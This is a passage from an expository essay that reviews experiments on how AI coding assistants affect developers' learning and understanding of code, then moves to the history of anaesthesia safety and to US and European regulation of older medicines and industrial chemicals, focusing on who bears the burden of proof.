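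The group with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17% gap. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010), which is fairly large for such a short exercise. The biggest gap was on questions about finding faults, probably because people working without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, since some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions to the AI.

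Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write all the code, finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Seven asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, taking 22 minutes and scoring 65%. Two let the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked good questions may have been keener to learn. Still, the results suggest that developers can get help from AI and understand the code too, if they make the effort.

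The experiment tested learning over about an hour, not whether a team can maintain a large program years later. Its assistant was also much weaker than the agents developers use now. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people using them don't even have to write questions. Some people will also use AI when told not to, as 35% of the no-AI group did in the first trial run.

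A second experiment, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), compared 29 programming students who used ChatGPT with 26 who could use Google but no AI. The ChatGPT group performed better but retained less. They regarded 45% of the code they submitted as their own, compared with 81% in the other group, a difference of about one standard deviation (g = 1.05). People may be less willing to take responsibility for code that feels like someone else's, even if they understand it. The pattern extends beyond programming, since *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments have repeatedly found people's unaided ability unchanged or lower after AI help.

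Code written with AI may be no harder for the next person to work on. *Echoes of AI* (2025) tested this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. Some added a feature to a web application with or without AI, and other developers then extended the result without AI. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whichever kind they inherited. But the application was small, and the experiment did not measure how well the original developers understood their own code.

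These results suggest that a developer can now produce code that a stranger could read and extend, while knowing little about it. If nobody on the team ever forms a theory of the program, it is dead in Naur's sense from the day it goes into use, and later programmers will have nobody to ask who has ever understood it.

However, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, found that they had begun writing down tacit knowledge, such as their standards and the background to a task, to direct AI agents. Sumner's porting guide is an example. Developers have often neglected documentation because its main readers would be successors they might never meet, whereas instructions for an AI agent are useful to the writer the same day. But these instructions can record only what developers know they know, so they would have missed the assumption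 check that also updated a list of files.

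## General anaesthetics, made safer without a known mechanism

General anaesthetics keep patients unconscious, still and free of pain during surgery. William Morton, a dentist in Boston, gave ether to a surgical patient in front of an audience on 16 October 1846, and surgeons in Europe were using it within months. Nobody knew how ether worked, and scientists still do not agree. More than 300 million people a year now have a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, a 2025 review.

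Unlike the developers of old software, the first people to use ether did not understand how it worked. While researchers looked for an explanation, anaesthetists had to stop the drugs from killing patients, and they made much more progress than the researchers did.

### The olive oil rule

The drugs that cause anaesthesia have little in common chemically. Xenon is a single atom, nitrous oxide has three atoms, and ether and halothane are larger molecules of different kinds. Drugs that act by fitting one molecule in the body tend to have similar shapes, so it was hard to see what molecule all of these could fit.

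Around 1900, Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton independently found something the drugs did share. Meyer measured how much of each substance it took to anaesthetise tadpoles, and compared this with how readily the substance dissolved in olive oil rather than water. The more soluble it was in oil, the less he needed. For gases, the Meyer-Overton rule is:

dose × solubility in oil ≈ constant

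The dose is the pressure of the drug in the lungs, in atmospheres, that stops half of patients from moving in response to pain. The solubility is the drug's concentration in oil divided by its concentration in the gas above the oil, once the two are in balance. Halothane's dose is about 0.0075 atmospheres, and Skyscape's *Comparative Solubilities of Inhaled Anesthetics* gives its solubility as 224, so the product is 1.68. Nitrous oxide's dose is 1.04 atmospheres and its solubility is 1.4, so the product is 1.46. Nitrous oxide's dose is about 139 times halothane's, but the two products differ by only 15%. The products differ more for some newer drugs, whose figures also come from Skyscape.

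| Anaesthetic | Dose (atmospheres) | Solubility in oil | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halothane | 0.0075 | 224 | 1.68 |
| Isoflurane | 0.0117 | 91 | 1.06 |
| Enflurane | 0.0163 | 97 | 1.58 |
| Sevoflurane | 0.018 | 47 | 0.85 |
| Desflurane | 0.066 | 19 | 1.25 |
| Nitrous oxide | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.46 |

The product measures how concentrated the drug would be in oil at the dose that works. If that concentration is about the same for every drug, anaesthesia might set in once enough of the drug has dissolved in some fatty part of the body. The obvious candidate was the membrane around each nerve cell, which is largely fat. Later researchers proposed that the dissolved drug makes the membrane swell, which disturbs the channels that nerve cells use to send signals.

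*General Anesthetics* (Čižmáriková, Habala and Valentová, 2025) gives two observations that fitted this theory. Raising the surrounding pressure, which might squeeze a swollen membrane back, reverses anaesthesia. Doses of different gases also add up, as expected if they all fill the same fat. For example, breathing 65% nitrous oxide provides about five-eighths of a full dose and cuts the sevoflurane a patient needs from 1.8% to about 0.66%, roughly three-eighths of a full dose.

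But the fat theory could not explain some exceptions to the rule. Some anaesthetics come in two mirror-image forms that dissolve equally well in fat but differ in strength. In nerve cells from molluscs, one form of isoflurane was about twice as effective as the other at triggering a particular electrical current. *Inhaled Anesthetics*, a 2024 review, notes that such differences are smaller in living animals than in the laboratory, but there should be none if solubility in fat were the whole explanation.

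*Are volatile anesthetics neuroprotective or neurotoxic?* points out that some chemicals resemble anaesthetics in structure and solubility but do not anaesthetise, and some of them cause convulsions instead. Alcohols with longer molecules are more soluble in fat, but beyond a certain length they stop getting stronger as anaesthetics. A small rise in body temperature disturbs membranes about as much as an anaesthetic does, yet a mild fever doesn't make people unconscious.

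### From fats to proteins

In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that the olive oil rule could hold even if fats were not the target. Their paper, *Do general anaesthetics act by competitive binding to specific receptors?*, describes experiments on luciferase, the protein that makes fireflies glow by acting on a smaller molecule called luciferin. Franks and Lieb added anaesthetics to the purified protein, with no membrane present, and measured the concentration that halved its activity. This was essentially the same as the concentration that anaesthetises animals, for substances whose strength varied 100,000-fold. The anaesthetics competed with luciferin for a place on the protein, which had room for one large anaesthetic molecule or more than one small one.

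People have no luciferase, so it could not be the target in the brain, but the experiment removed the main argument for fats as the target. A water-repelling pocket in a protein attracts the same molecules as olive oil does, so the rule could not show whether the drugs acted on fats or proteins. The pocket's limited size would also explain why alcohols stop getting stronger beyond a certain length. For 85 years the rule had predicted doses fairly well, and people had taken this as evidence that the drugs acted on fats, although it fitted action on proteins equally well. By 1994, in *Molecular and cellular mechanisms of general anaesthesia*, Franks and Lieb considered it clear that anaesthetics act directly on proteins, and perhaps on only a few.

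The leading candidate was the GABA-A receptor, a protein on nerve cells. When GABA, one of the brain's chemical messengers, attaches to the receptor, a channel opens that makes the cell less likely to fire. Several anaesthetics strengthen this effect. To test whether this matters in a living animal, researchers bred mice with a tiny change in one part of the receptor, β3, that made it less sensitive to anaesthetics. If a drug works through that part, these mice should resist it.

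*Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* (Zeller, Arras and colleagues, 2007) reports that the injected drugs etomidate and propofol stop movement only through receptors containing β3, while isoflurane, which patients inhale, acts partly through them. In a 2023 study, *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*, etomidate strongly sedated ordinary mice but had little effect on mice with an altered β2, another part of the receptor.

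Researchers come close to understanding etomidate's mechanism, because they can change one part and predict which of the drug's effects will weaken. The mouse experiment with isoflurane is hard to interpret. *Isoflurane Potentiation of GABAA Receptors Is Reduced but Not Eliminated* reports that the altered receptor still responds to isoflurane, but more weakly. The mice may have stayed partly sensitive because their receptors did, so the receptor might matter more than the first results suggested.

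Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, collected measurements from 310 laboratory studies and found that most anaesthetics act on many proteins at similar concentrations. Propofol, which textbooks and papers often treat as a typical GABA drug, needs 5.44 micromoles per litre to reach half its maximum effect on the most common GABA-A receptor in the brain, but only 3.13 for one type of nicotinic receptor and 4.19 for a channel called HCN1. Etomidate, ketamine and the sedative dexmedetomidine were more selective. Kale and colleagues argue that each drug causes anaesthesia through its own combination of targets.

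Those gaps in potency are small, and potency in a dish does not show which protein matters in a patient. Results from the altered mice suggest that propofol stops movement by acting on GABA-A receptors, even if it also affects other proteins. But mice without HCN1 needed a 47% higher dose of propofol to lose consciousness. Propofol may well stop movement mainly through one protein and cause unconsciousness through several.

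Other researchers think the explanation lies in networks of nerve cells rather than in single proteins. *Neural Circuit Mechanisms of General Anaesthesia Induction* reviewed this approach in 2025. A minority still favour a single target. *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, also from 2025, uses the old olive oil rule to argue for microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. The fat theory has also returned in a new form, in which anaesthetics displace a particular fatty molecule in the membrane, which activates a potassium channel. In 2025, nearly 180 years after Morton's demonstration, Čižmáriková and colleagues found that scientists had reached no final agreement.

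### Counting deaths and near misses

Doctors learned early that anaesthetics could kill. Hannah Greener, a patient in the 1840s, was dead two minutes after her operation began. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 1999), her doctor had no monitor except perhaps a finger on her pulse, and knew little about the drug or how to revive her. Monitoring remained simple until the 1960s, consisting of a blood pressure cuff, a heart trace, a stethoscope and the anaesthetist's vigilance, according to Islam and Auerbach in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*.

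Beecher and Todd (1954), in *A study of the deaths associated with anesthesia and surgery*, made the first large count of deaths from anaesthesia. They reviewed 7,977 deaths among 599,548 patients at ten American university hospitals between 1948 and 1952, judged the main cause of each, and found that anaesthesia had killed one patient in 1,560. They calculated that in 1952 it killed 2.4 times as many people as polio, and called for doctors to treat it as a major public health problem.

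Death counts show how large the problem is but not how to fix it, and deaths at any one hospital were too rare to reveal a pattern. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* describes how the engineer Jeffrey Cooper and his colleagues tried a method from aviation in 1978. They asked staff about critical incidents, meaning preventable mistakes and failures that harmed a patient or could have. Such incidents are much more common than deaths, and the people involved can usually say what happened.

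The team collected 359 incidents from 47 interviews at one teaching hospital. Human error played a part in 82% of them and outright equipment failure in only 14%. Breathing tubes came loose, staff changed gas flows by accident, and people picked up the wrong syringe. Poorly designed equipment made many of the errors easier to commit. Staff remembered an unknown fraction of the mistakes, so the team could not tell how often each kind happened, only which kinds were relatively common.

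The interviews also bore on a question that reasoning alone could not have settled, which was whether changing anaesthetists during an operation made it safer. At the first hospital, the incoming anaesthetist often discovered an error. Early results from a second hospital showed that changeovers caused as many incidents as they uncovered, so the benefit seemed to depend on how carefully staff handed over. Cooper, Newbower and Kitz (1984), in *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management*, extended the work to 139 interviews and more than 1,000 incidents, and suggested grouping incidents by what would have prevented them rather than by how badly they ended.

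### The Harvard monitoring standards

Lawsuits gave hospitals a reason to act. Eichhorn (2020) recalls in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* that in the early 1980s anaesthetists made up 3% of the doctors at Harvard's teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice insurance payments. Harvard set up a committee in response, which Eichhorn chaired, and Cooper helped write up its standards. The medical school adopted the standards, the first detailed, compulsory rules of their kind, in March 1985 and published them in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986). The department had expected resistance but met none.

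*Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring??* (Gravenstein, 1986) reproduces the rules, which are short and can be followed without a theory of how anaesthetics work. Staff had to measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, continuously display the heart's electrical activity, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. Ventilators needed an alarm for loose connections, and anaesthetic machines needed one for low oxygen.

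The American Society of Anesthesiologists adopted similar national standards in October 1986. The first standard required an anaesthetist to stay in the room throughout the operation, which some had not been doing. The society chose the word "standards" over "guidelines" so that a doctor who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient would almost certainly lose in court.

Nobody had tested whether the rules worked. Gravenstein wrote at the time that doctors would "search in vain for scientific evidence" that any set of rules helped the average patient. Eichhorn argues that a randomised trial was impossible because it would have needed an enormous number of patients and an unmonitored group that no ethical doctor could allow. He instead cites a more than fivefold fall in catastrophic accidents at the Harvard hospitals, and a 66% cut in their anaesthetists' insurance premiums between 1986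 and 1991. The premium cut suggests that insurers also saw less risk. But Eichhorn helped write the rules, and his before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of other changes in the same years.

### How much safer, and because of what

*Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012) combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. Deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell from 357 per million before the 1970s to 52 in the 1970s and 1980s, and to 34 in the 1990s and 2000s. Patients having surgery were sicker in the later decades, so the figures may understate the improvement.

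Most of that fall came too early for the Harvard standards to have caused it. In richer countries the rate fell from 32 per million in the 1970s and 1980s to 25 afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. Deaths to which anaesthesia contributed along with other causes fell more clearly in those countries, from 234 per million to 85. Bainbridge and colleagues list many possible reasons, including better training, drugs, monitoring, antibiotics and intensive care, but the studies were not detailed enough to separate their effects.

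Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, doubted that anaesthesia had become much safer in recent years. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government, had presented anaesthesia as a model for the rest of medicine because deaths had supposedly fallen from two per 10,000 anaesthetics in the 1980s to one per 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse reviewed rates published since 1966 and found them roughly stable in recent decades, though researchers differed widely in what they counted. The lowest rate in the review, about one in 200,000, included only deaths during surgery from anaesthesia alone among fairly healthy patients. Lagasse also found that anaesthetists' errors had contributed to about one death per 13,000 anaesthetics at two hospital networks in the 1990s.

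Recent rates are low by any of these definitions. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* reports that most studies since 2010 found less than one anaesthesia-related death per 10,000 anaesthetics, two or three times better than in the 1980s. *A Retrospective Study on Canine and Feline Mortality during Anaesthesia*, a veterinary paper that includes human figures for comparison, cites a study of 785,467 patients in which anaesthesia alone killed about five per million. Beecher and Todd's rate was about 640 per million. The two studies counted deaths differently, but that can hardly explain a gap this large.

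Researchers did manage to run a randomised trial of one monitor, the pulse oximeter, which shines light through a finger to measure oxygen in the blood. The American standards have required one since 1989. In Denmark, researchers randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to have an oximeter or not. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low oxygen 19 times as often and changed patients' care in response. Yet 10% of their patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and the same number died in each group. Signs that the heart was short of oxygen appeared in 12 patients with oximeters and 26 without, but this was one of many comparisons and could be due to chance. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery*, a 2014 review of five trials, found no evidence that oximeters improve patients' outcomes.

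The trial was much too small to show whether oximeters prevent deaths from anaesthesia. At the rate Bainbridge and colleagues give for the 1970s and 1980s, anaesthesia alone would have killed about one of the 20,802 patients. But the result counts against the idea that oximeters prevent many ordinary complications, at least where care is already good. It also shows how misleading staff experience can be as evidence, since four-fifths of the anaesthetists in the trial said they felt more secure with an oximeter.

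Much of the improvement in the safety of anaesthesia probably came from monitoring, standards and the study of incidents, together with better drugs and training. No single measure can clearly be credited with it.

### Why safety did not have to wait

Anaesthesia became safer without a theory of how the drugs work. Differences between countries also suggest that safety depends on other factors. In the 1990s and 2000s, anaesthesia alone killed 141 patients per million in poorer countries and 25 per million in richer ones, though doctors in neither could explain how the drugs cause unconsciousness. Hospitals in poorer countries may handle more emergencies, which would account for some of the gap. Much of the rest is presumably due to equipment, staff and training.

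Anaesthesia, like aspirin before 1995, is an example of what Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, but anaesthetists did understand some of the mechanisms that mattered. They knew that the brain dies without oxygen, that blood carries oxygen from the lungs, and that a patient attached to a loose tube cannot breathe. Many of the worst accidents were failures in this supply of oxygen. An anaesthetist who cannot explain why propofol causes unconsciousness can still see that a patient has stopped breathing and know what to do.

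The setting also made learning unusually easy. A trained person watches each patient throughout the operation, and most serious trouble shows within minutes, often while there is still time to correct it. Propofol is chemically the same for every patient, so what doctors learn from one operation applies to later ones. Doctors have millions of operations to learn from, and a patient who does badly on one drug can usually be given a different one.

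Watching patients closely helps much less with harm that appears slowly. Doctors largely gave up halothane over concerns about liver damage, though researchers have recently questioned how great the danger was. Monitors in an operating theatre cannot show whether a baby will later have trouble learning to read, and researchers disagree about whether anaesthetics harm or protect the developing brain. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics*, a 2025 review, argues that researchers need to understand how the drugs act on molecules to make sense of the conflicting results.

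## Medicines and industrial chemicals reviewed after they were on sale

The benefits and harms of most medicines and industrial chemicals are harder to see than those of an anaesthetic, which an anaesthetist can observe within minutes. A patient who recovers after taking a pill might have recovered without it, and a worker who develops cancer may have breathed in the solvent responsible twenty years earlier. Someone has to gather evidence about these products deliberately, but for much of the twentieth century American companies could sell them without doing so.

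The United States later reviewed medicines and industrial chemicals that were already on sale. By 1984 it had settled the status of 3,276 older medicines. It began reviewing industrial chemicals in 1979, and by 2016 it had restricted only five substances or groups of substances. The chemicals were harder to assess, but the laws on medicines and chemicals also set different burdens of proof, meaning different rules on who must produce the evidence and what happens to the product if nobody does.

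### Thirty panels of specialists

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe before they could sell it, but not that it worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly outside the United States, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The new requirement also covered drugs already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 3,400 drugs only for safety, according to its *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, and now had to evaluate whether they worked. The review also covered an even larger number of copies and close relatives of these drugs, which companies were selling without any approval.

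The FDA gave the first assessment to the National Academy of Sciences, a private institution that advises the government. *The Drug Efficacy Study*, by the Academy, describes how 180 specialists worked in thirty panels from 1966, covering fields such as allergy, surgery and heart disease. Companies submitted a case for each drug and answered requests for more evidence. The panels also used the FDA's files and the medical literature, but they ran no trials of their own. They judged each claim for a drug separately, since a drug might relieve pain but do nothing for a fever. There were more than 16,000 claims, according to Wikipedia's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*.

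A panel could rate a claim effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. If a claim got one of the two middle ratings, the maker had a limited time to find better evidence. A panel could rate a product that mixed several drugs "ineffective as a fixed combination" if nobody had shown that each ingredient contributed. The last rating, "effective, but", meant that the drug worked but the panel had some reservation. This rating caused trouble, and in 1971, two years after the panels finished, the Academy held a meeting to clarify what it meant, and specialists re-evaluated drugs with that rating in fields from allergy to surgery.

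The panels also wrote general advice on using whole classes of drugs. The appendixes to the final report, the National Research Council's *Drug Efficacy Study* (1969), include statements on steroids for patients in shock, digitalis for the heart, and mouthwashes. All of this was operational understanding, since the panels did not have to explain how a drug worked.

### The court fights over evidence

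The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a drug worked, which it defined as adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. A well-controlled study compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. Many older drugs had never been tested this way, and their makers relied on sales figures and the opinions of prescribing doctors.

Upjohn made Panalba, a product that combined two antibiotics. A panel rated it ineffective as a fixed combination, and when the FDA moved to take it off the market, Upjohn sued, pointing out that doctors had prescribed it widely for years. In 1970 a federal appeals court held that commercial success and acceptance by doctors did not amount to substantial evidence. Public health groups also sued the FDA, because they thought it was moving too slowly, and in 1972 another court gave the agency a timetable.

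The most important case reached the Supreme Court in 1973. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning made Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour and period pain, and the FDA had withdrawn the drug's approval without giving the company a hearing. The Court held that the FDA could refuse a hearing if a company's evidence plainly fell short of the legal standard, and that doctors' beliefs about a drug, however sincere, could not meet that standard. Hynson still won a hearing because it had submitted studies that might have met the standard.

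The Hynson decision made it practical to finish the review. The Court recognised that the FDA could never get through thousands of products if it had to hold a hearing on each one, including those whose makers had nothing to present. Afterwards, a company had to produce a suitable study before it could get a hearing. In related cases decided the same day, the Court confirmed the FDA's authority over copies of the drugs under review.

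### The count in 1984 and the cases still open

Wikipedia's count for 1984 covers 3,443 products: 2,225 found effective, 1,051 found not effective and 167 still pending. Nearly a third of the products with a decision had failed. Doctors had prescribed many of these for decades, so a medicine's long use was a poor guide to whether it worked.

"Not effective" meant that a drug lacked substantial evidence of effectiveness. A drug could lack that evidence because its maker had never paid for a good trial, so some of the 1,051 may have helped patients. In those cases, the review ended the sale of a poorly understood product without establishing whether it worked. The FDA could do this only because the burden of proof was on the maker.

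The review is still not quite finished. In May 2026 the FDA published a final decision on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen, in a case whose number dates from 1976. The FDA lists five other proceedings as open, all with case numbers from the 1970s. They include one on amphetamines and two on Donnatal, which combines a barbiturate with drugs that calm the gut. The burden of proof has been on the makers throughout, but the FDA's policy is to let drugs stay on the market while their proceedings are open, so a company with weak evidence gains from every year of delay.

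### The trap in the chemicals law

Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976 so that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could gather information about industrial chemicals and restrict dangerous ones. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and companies could keep selling them. The law allowed the EPA to review these chemicals but did not require it to. Bergeson and Engler (2026) write in *TSCA Chemical Safety* that the law set clear goals but gave no mandate to achieve them.

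The EPA also had little power to get the information it needed, because it had to have evidence about a chemical before it could make a company test it. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005), the agency could require testing of an existing chemical only by issuing a formal rule. It first had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made large quantities of it and that many people, or much of the environment, might be exposed to it.

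Showing exposure, the alternative to showing risk, was also difficult. The EPA needed to know how many workers and consumers were exposed to a chemical, whether they inhaled it or absorbed it through the skin, how much they took in, and for how long. It had to estimate most of this, because nobody could measure exposure to thousands of chemicals in homes and factories. Each testing rule took two to ten years. By 2005 the EPA had issued such rules for 185 chemicals and had reviewed only about 2% of the chemicals on the market in 1979.

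The law also gave companies a reason not to test their chemicals, because a company that learned that its chemical posed a substantial risk had to tell the EPA immediately. In 1998 the EPA checked what was publicly known about 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in amounts of more than a million pounds a year. Only 7% had all six basic kinds of data that international guidelines listed for a first look at a chemical's hazards, and 43% had none.

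The EPA began negotiating voluntary testing agreements with companies in 1979. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the agency could not use these agreements in place of formal rules for chemicals that an official committee had marked for testing. The agency then devised enforceable agreements, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. In 1998 it started a larger voluntary programme to get data on about 2,800 high-volume chemicals. Many companies took part, but nobody agreed to provide the data for some 300 of the chemicals.

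Even the information the EPA held was hard for others to use. In about 95% of their notices for new chemicals, companies claimed that some of the information was confidential, and the EPA generally could not share that information with state regulators. It had the staff to challenge only about 14 claims a year. Companies withdrew nearly all of the claims it challenged, which suggests that many claims were weak, though the EPA had chosen to challenge those that looked most doubtful.

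### The asbestos ruling

Asbestos, a fibrous mineral once common in insulation and brake linings, should have been easy to regulate. Breathing it causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, and a panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 the EPA banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued lives saved in later years. The ban would cost between $450 million and $800 million by its estimate, or about $2.2 million to $5.4 million for each life saved.

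Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos is toxic. It objected partly because the EPA had estimated some of the ban's benefits with a method it revealed only after the public hearings had closed. It also held that the EPA had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to protect people, as the law then required. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option and worked upwards, weighing the costs and benefits of each. The EPA had not calculated the risks that milder options would leave, because it believed no level of exposure was safe.

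The EPA knew more about asbestos than about almost any other chemical on its list, but it still lost in court because it had not compared in detail every rule it might have written instead. A company defending a medicine had to prove only one thing about one product, whereas the EPA had to prove that its choice of policy was right.

Rothschild (2024) writes that the chemicals law was long considered a dead letter after this defeat, and that the EPA did not try again to ban a chemical under it. By 2005 the agency had used its main power over existing chemicals to regulate only five substances or groups of substances, including asbestos. It issued the last of those rules in 1990 and added none before Congress changed the law in 2016.

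### The 2016 reform

According to Yen and Bowers (2021), in *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*, Congress amended the law partly because of long-standing concerns that the EPA lacked the authority to obtain information and regulate chemicals. The amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement, let the EPA order tests without a full rule, and required it to review existing chemicals. *What the New TSCA Has Accomplished* describes a three-stage process in which the EPA prioritizes chemicals, evaluates their risks, and writes rules for those that pose an unreasonable risk. The EPA has seven years to complete all three stages for a chemical, and must have at least 20 chemicals under evaluation at any time.

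After the reform, the EPA still has to show that an existing chemical presents an unreasonable risk, and the chemical normally stays on sale until the agency does so. The EPA has missed most of its deadlines, and GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that poor workforce planning was partly to blame. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the agency had not used its new power to order tests since October 2024.

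As of 22 October 2026, EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* listed 38 chemicals. The EPA had completed evaluations of 22 and published drafts for another ten, but not for the remaining six. At that pace, it would need more than a thousand years to evaluate as many chemicals as it examined in its 1998 check. That comparison is a little unfair, since many of those chemicals may not need a full evaluation and the EPA had to set up the new system first. But a court has had to order it to complete eleven evaluations by the end of 2026. By late October, it had finished one of them and had not yet published a draft for one of the others.

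The EPA had turned only five of the 22 evaluations into final rules, and each of those rules has faced a lawsuit. By June 2026 it also planned to amend two of them and wanted to reconsider part of a third. In September the Fifth Circuit, which had also rejected the asbestos ban, overturned the rule on methylene chloride. This solvent, used in paint strippers, can kill people who breathe it. The EPA had found an unreasonable risk in 47 of the 53 uses it examined, and in 2024 it banned all consumer uses and most commercial ones. Bergeson (2026), in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*, reports that the court also threw out the finding of risk behind the rule, so the conclusion of one of the 22 evaluations no longer stands.

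The judges strongly criticised how the EPA had assessed the risk. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, expects the ruling to affect other chemicals, because it means the agency cannot dismiss evidence in its files without a very good justification. Hitchcock (2026), who writes for a group that campaigns against toxic chemicals, complains in *Court’s methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* that the court has sent the EPA back to the beginning after 12 years of work.

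Courts can also fault the EPA for doing too little. In May 2026 another appeals court found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for not regulating some of the ways decaBDE escapes, such as through waste water. DecaBDE is a flame retardant covered by a stricter part of the law. The agency therefore needs evidence whether it restricts such a chemical or leaves it alone.

Congress may change the law again. Committees in both houses have drafted amendments, and more than 30 scientists, health professionals and campaigners have urged the Senate not to weaken the law (SEJ, *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk*, 2026). The EPA has adopted a new approach to speed up its late reviews, but a watchdog has warned that the approach compromises safety (Borst, *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews*, 2026).

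### No data, no market

The European Union chose the opposite rule in REACH, a law it adopted in 2006. A company must register any chemical it makes or imports in amounts of a tonne or more a year, with some exceptions, and submit data about it. From ten tonnes a year, it must also submit a safety assessment. A company may not sell a chemical it has failed to register, a principle known as "no data, no market". Companies had to register existing chemicals by deadlines between 2010 and 2018, starting with those made in the largest amounts and some of the most hazardous.

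Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances under European law, while the EPA had required tests on 185 in its first 26 years of reviewing chemicals. GAO told Congress in 2009 that European law generally gives the public greater access to information about chemicals than American law does.

A chemical can be registered without being well understood, because companies write their own submissions and the European Chemicals Agency does not check the quality of every study before registration. When the agency examines submissions in detail, it often finds that required safety information is missing. Sometimes a company has relied on tests of another chemical without good grounds for treating the two as similar. The agency then asks for more information, and the chemical usually stays on sale in the meantime, as medicines do while the FDA's old proceedings remain open. Officials have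 restricted only a small fraction of the registered substances, because they still have to decide what the data mean and whether a restriction is justified.

REACH also makes it easy for a company to meet its formal requirements. A company that wants to sell a chemical has a strong reason to submit something, but less reason to submit a study that might reveal a problem. The American panels of the 1960s partly avoided this problem because independent specialists judged each company's evidence.

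| Review | Who had to produce evidence | What happened without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American medicines from 1962 | The maker | The drug had to leave the market after a final decision | 3,276 of 3,443 products settled by 1984 |
| American chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | Mostly the regulator | The chemical stayed on sale | Five substances or groups restricted |
| American chemicals since 2016 | Mostly the regulator, with more power to order tests | The chemical stays on sale | 22 evaluations and five rules, one of them since overturned |
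| European chemicals under REACH | The maker or importer | The company may not sell the chemical | More than 20,000 substances registered, many with gaps in the data |

### Why the medicines review got further

The best evidence that the burden of proof mattered comes from the American chemicals law, which before 2016 treated new chemicals differently from existing ones. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, so the EPA often knew very little about it. If a new chemical might be dangerous and the EPA lacked the data to judge it, the agency could restrict the chemical until the data arrived. According to GAO's 2005 audit, the EPA's reviews led to some action on more than 3,500 of 32,000 new chemicals. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 of these, sometimes after learning that the EPA planned to demand tests or impose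 controls.

The same agency, using much the same scientific methods, had restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. Part of this difference arises for the reason David Collingridge described. A company can drop a new chemical before it has customers or a factory, whereas an existing chemical already has both. Many of the actions on new chemicals were also much milder than a ban. Still, a gap this large is hard to explain without the different consequences of missing evidence for new and existing chemicals.

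The number of products explains less of the EPA's slow progress than it first appears to. The EPA faced 62,000 existing chemicals, about 18 times the number of medicines the FDA had to review. But its 1998 check covered only 2,863 chemicals, fewer than the FDA's medicines, and after almost twenty years of reviews the EPA still had no basic data on 43% of them. If numbers had been the main obstacle, the EPA could have made much more progress by starting with the chemicals that companies made in the largest amounts.

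The review of medicines also had a clear test of success. Each drug came with a claim, such as that it relieved pain, and the panels could check whether a controlled study supported it. Industrial chemicals such as paint stripper are not sold with claims about whether they cause cancer. The EPA would have to consider many possible harms to many kinds of people before calling a chemical safe, and it would never be obvious when it had looked for enough of them.

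### Was the chemicals task simply harder?

Someone defending the chemicals law could argue that the burden of proof had little to do with the result, because a panel of 180 specialists could not have settled the questions about chemicals by reading. Patients take a known dose of a medicine for a known reason, and researchers can ethically give it to half of the people in a trial. Researchers cannot ethically expose people to a suspected poison for twenty years, so they must rely on animal studies, on workers whose exposures are unknown, and on comparisons with similar chemicals. A chemical may also have dozens of uses, each with its own risk, as methylene chloride does.

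Banning a medicine also has different consequences from banning an industrial chemical. When the FDA removed a medicine that did not work, patients lost little and could often take something better. A useful chemical may have no good substitute, or the substitute may also be dangerous, so a regulator has to consider what people would use instead. In 1979, a rule that removed every chemical without complete data would have shut down much of American industry, so Congress had reason to leave existing chemicals on the market while the EPA looked into them.

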